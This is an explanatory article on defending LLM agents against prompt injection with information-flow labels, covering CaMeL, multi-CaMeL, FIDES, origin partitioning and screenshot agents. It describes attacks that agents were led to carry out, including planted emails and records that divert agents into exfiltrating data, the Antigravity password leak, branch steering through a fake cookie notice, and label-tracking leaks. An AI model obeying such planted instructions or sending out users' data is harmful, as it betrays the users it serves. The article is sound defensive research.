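Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label attached when software copies or combines the data, and checks the label before the data goes anywhere. The labels have to exist outside the model to provide a guarantee. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) point out that if a model sees only text, an attacker can imitate any marker meant to show who wrote a passage.

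CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, applies this method to agents. It builds on a 2023 design that Willison (2025) describes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In that design, a privileged model plans the work from the user's request and never reads outside content, while a quarantined model reads that content but can't use tools.

Separating the models stops a planted email from adding a step to the plan, but the email can still change the data a planned step uses. For example, the quarantined model might return an attacker's address as the finance department's. CaMeL adds labels and policy checks to address this problem.

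Suppose the employee asks the agent to find the finance contact in the latest email about claims and send that person her taxi receipt. A stranger has just sent an email that gives a false address. CaMeL would handle the address as follows:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the email, extracts the address, fetches the receipt and sends it. This plan is fixed before any model reads the email.
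2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and labels it as coming from an untrusted sender.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the false address. It has to answer in the format of an email address, so it can't pass on a paragraph of instructions.
4. The interpreter stores the address with the email's label. The privileged model never sees the address.
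5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy that requires a trusted recipient. The address came from an untrusted email and isn't on the employee's list of known contacts, so the interpreter blocks the message or asks her to approve it.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Let $S(x)$ be the sources of value $x$ and $R(x)$ its permitted readers. In a simple version of the scheme, a value $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ has

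$$S(z) = S(x) \cup S(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

A policy can allow the agent to send $z$ to a recipient only if that recipient is in $R(z)$.

The same rule can prevent a leak that involves no attacker. The employee and the finance department may both read the receipt, but only she may read her full record of travel costs. If the agent combines the receipt and the record in one file, only she may read that file, so the policy would stop the agent from sending it to the finance department.

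CaMeL can also keep data from the company that runs the planning model. Reading an email is easier than planning, so a smaller quarantined model could do it on the employee's own computer. The company would then see her request but not her emails.

### AgentDojo and the cost in completed tasks

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 629 tests of whether planted instructions can divert the agent. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and that the agent completed about as many tasks with CaMeL as without it.

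Other tests found a much larger drop in task completion. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of tasks it completed in AgentDojo's banking section. The choice of policy also matters. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares a policy that checks where data came from with one from FIDES, an information-flow system similar to CaMeL. Both were used with AgentDojo's own tool filter, in which a language model decides from the user's request which tools the agent may use.

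| Protection | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tool filter only | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tool filter and source policy | 62.5% | 63.8% |
| Tool filter and FIDES policy | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The source policy lowered the task completion rate by 21 percentage points when nobody attacked, but by only 9 under attack, because the attacks also made the agent with only the filter complete fewer tasks. The FIDES policy reduced the number of completed tasks by more than half in both conditions. In everyday use, an employee could unblock some tasks by approving a step, but she would then face more prompts.

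How much policy enforcement reduces task completion can vary between designs. Garby and colleagues built an agent that always enforces its policies. On the banking tasks, which are only part of AgentDojo, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks. It resisted the attacks in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs. They also gave computer-checked proofs that their interpreter tracks labels correctly, but these don't guarantee that someone has written a policy against every harmful action.

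### Labels that go missing

While developing their own system, Garby and colleagues found two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. One concerns steps that the program skips. Suppose a program sets a variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays "yes" and keeps its public label, so the program can send it to a stranger and reveal that the balance is high.

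The other gap is in the software that restarts a program after a failure. Whether a policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question. Ten attempts are enough to identify any number from 0 to 1,023. Exploiting either gap requires a suitable program, and CaMeL's privileged model writes the program without seeing the attacker's text. Both gaps are therefore probably hard to exploit, but they show that CaMeL's guarantee is incomplete.

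Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, gave a task to three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, which contained a planted instruction, and an orchestrator put the summary into its request to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the data to an outside address.

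This matters for the taxi claim if an orchestrator gives device agents their subtasks in ordinary language, because text from a stranger's email could then enter the instructions for the agent that operates the claims website. Peters-Gill and colleagues' protocol, multi-CaMeL, prevents this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the receiving agent's planner gets only the instructions.

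On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL protection and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to 0.0% is small, so the successful attack on the three agents is better evidence that the protocol is needed. Multi-CaMeL reduced the number of completed tasks, but only modestly with the strongest models.

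### Labels that spread too far

Careful tracking can create the opposite problem, which researchers call label creep. Once an agent has read something sensitive, the system labels everything the agent produces afterwards as sensitive. In the taxi claim, an agent that has read one private text message might no longer be able to enter the fare on the form, even though the fare came from the receipt.

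In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) studied how far the arrangement of agents can limit the spread of sensitive labels. They simulated tasks with 20 tool calls, without using a language model. In a system of five agents, the share of tool calls with a sensitive label was about five percentage points higher when everything went through an orchestrator than when agents communicated directly. The orchestrator picks up labels from everything that passes through it. Assigning sensitive work to a few agents reduced the spread, but no arrangement prevented it completely.

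More precise tracking may help. *Sightline* (2026) presents a method that estimates which inputs influenced a tool call and keeps only their labels. In an AgentDojo test, it removed more unnecessary labels than most of the alternatives and let none of 34 attack calls through. With so few calls, the true failure rate could be as high as about 8%. The method also gives a weaker guarantee than keeping every label, because it relies on estimates.

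The other option is declassification, which means deliberately relaxing a label. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems need it. FIDES has an optional rule that lets very restricted values through, such as a yes-or-no answer or an item from a short list. If the claims website accepts 20 cost codes, an email can determine which code the agent uses, but a choice among 20 carries only

$$\log_2 20 \approx 4.3 \text{ bits}$$

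of information, far too little for an instruction. An attacker could still make the agent choose the wrong code.

Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at a particular run can't tell whether such an exception was harmless or a leak. In their system, a program can relax a label only with an explicit command, so reviewers can find and examine each exception.

### Partitioning by origin

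A system doesn't need to track every value if the agent can reach only a few places. Web browsers already separate sites by origin (the protocol, host name and port in a web address), so a page from one origin normally can't read pages from another. An agent that works across several tabs gets around this separation because it can read a page in one tab and type what it learned into another.

Google Chrome restores some of the separation by limiting which sites its agent may read from and which it may write to. Suppose the employee is signed in to 30 sites. An unrestricted agent could move data from any of them to any other, which gives $30 \times 29 = 870$ possible routes. If the agent may read only her webmail and the claims website, and write only to the claims website, the only route left is from her webmail to the claims website.

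The limits have to cover every request that can carry data, including page loads. Willison (2025), in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes an attack that the security firm PromptArmor demonstrated on Google's Antigravity coding tool. A web page with hidden instructions made the agent collect passwords and code from the user's files, then send them out by having a browser agent open a malicious site. A list of permitted sites would have blocked this if it applied to opening pages as well as submitting forms. Meta suggests a related restriction that lets an agent visit addresses from trusted sources but not ones it has put together itself.

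Origins are often too broad to separate trusted from untrusted content. Every message in the employee's webmail has the same origin, whether it comes from the finance department or a stranger. An attacker may also have an account on a file-sharing site that she needs. If a model can add sites to the list after reading a malicious page, the page can influence which sites it adds, so a separate component should make that decision.

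Partitioning is still useful because it doesn't require tracking how a model transforms each value. An employer could combine partitioning with labels, using origins to block the agent from accessing the employee's bank and labels to distinguish emails from different senders.

### Agents that work from screenshots

CaMeL was designed for tools with clear functions and labelled inputs, so it is hard to apply to agents that work through a screen. A screenshot can show the employee's own text, a company form and an advertisement side by side, without marking who wrote what. The agent's actions are also hard to check, because a policy can evaluate a request to send an email, but a click at certain coordinates could submit a claim or delete it, depending on what is on the screen. Origin limits don't help with desktop programs either, because there may be no web request to check.

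*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) presents a partial solution. A privileged model, which never sees the screen, writes a plan in advance with branches for many situations, such as a pop-up covering the page. A quarantined model looks at the screen and answers questions written into the plan, such as whether the login page is open and where the button is. Its answers determine which branch the interpreter follows, but they can't add new branches.

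These plans contain an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches in the plans for AgentDojo. About half of each plan is fallback steps that a particular run doesn't use.

The researchers report that the protected agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance when allowed five attempts per task. Of 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection, the protected version completed 62 within five attempts, but only 31 on the first. The protection therefore reduces performance much more for someone who runs a task only once.

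Tasks involving several applications were especially difficult. With a small open model handling the screen, the system completed 11 of 100 such tasks within three attempts, compared with 66 of the other 239. Performance depended mainly on the planner, so newer models would probably do better.

An agent with a fixed plan is also vulnerable to branch steering, in which an attacker leads the agent down a harmful branch that the plan already contains. Many plans include a step to close a cookie notice. Foerster and colleagues made an advertisement look like a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Comparing the screen with the page's code stopped the attack for some advertisements but not others. Asking a second model to check the first was also unreliable, and broader checks interrupted legitimate work.

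The best available response is to use labelled connectors wherever they exist and the screen only for applications without them. For the taxi claim, a mail connector could identify the sender of the cost code even if the agent had to fill in the form through the screen.

### Writing policies and changing plans

Someone has to write and maintain the policies on which transfers are acceptable. Willison is wary of any system that leaves this to users, because he finds such rules difficult himself, even after two decades of working on application security. He hopes for well-chosen defaults and a clear interface.

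Employers and software makers can write many of these policies, because a policy can apply to a tool rather than to a single task. A company could write one rule for its claims form, such as "the cost code must come from the finance department", and use it for every employee. Policies for personal tasks are harder to write, because no administrator knows which of a user's friends should see the user's address.

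Language models can also help draft rules. The system that Nikolaou and colleagues built translates requirements from ordinary language into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. If $s$ means that the agent submits a claim and $a$ means that the employee has approved it, the rule that approval must come first is

$$\mathbf{AG}(s \Rightarrow a),$$

which means that in every possible run, whenever the agent submits the claim, she has already approved it.

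A program then checks the whole plan against the rules before any tool runs. If the plan could break a rule, the program shows how, and the planning model tries to fix the plan. Checking first avoids having to stop halfway through a task and undo earlier steps. But the check can reject safe plans, because it simplifies how loops behave. It also can't correct a rule that misstates what the employee wanted, so she or her employer still has to review the translation.

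Another objection to fixed plans is that people often want an agent to adapt to what it finds. The paper that Willison (2025) discusses in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* openly accepts this trade-off, and its designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Suppose the finance department's email says that fares above $40 need a manager's approval. If the plan has no step for getting that approval, the agent can't add one in response to the email.

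The planner can prepare for foreseeable changes by writing extra branches into the plan. FIDES is more flexible because it calls the planner again after every step while hiding untrusted content from it. In the screenshot tests, that approach used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with about twice as many for CaMeL's single plan. Neither method lets the contents of an email determine a completely new series of steps.

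When an unexpected change comes up, the agent can stop and show the employee the email. If she agrees that the claim needs approval, she can add that step to her request, and the planner can treat it as her instruction. This takes her some time, but she still makes the decision.

### Correct flows with wrong content

A transfer can satisfy every policy and still carry the wrong information. If the agent misreads the $43 fare as $48, the policy still allows the amount to go to the claims website because it is correctly labeled as coming from the receipt. Similarly, Bhattarai and Vu note that a user with permission to send email can still send harmful messages. They argue for enforced boundaries as one layer of protection among several.

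Labels can make the error easier to find because they show whoever checks the claim which photo the amount came from. But if the photo is blurred, a second reading might still give $48.
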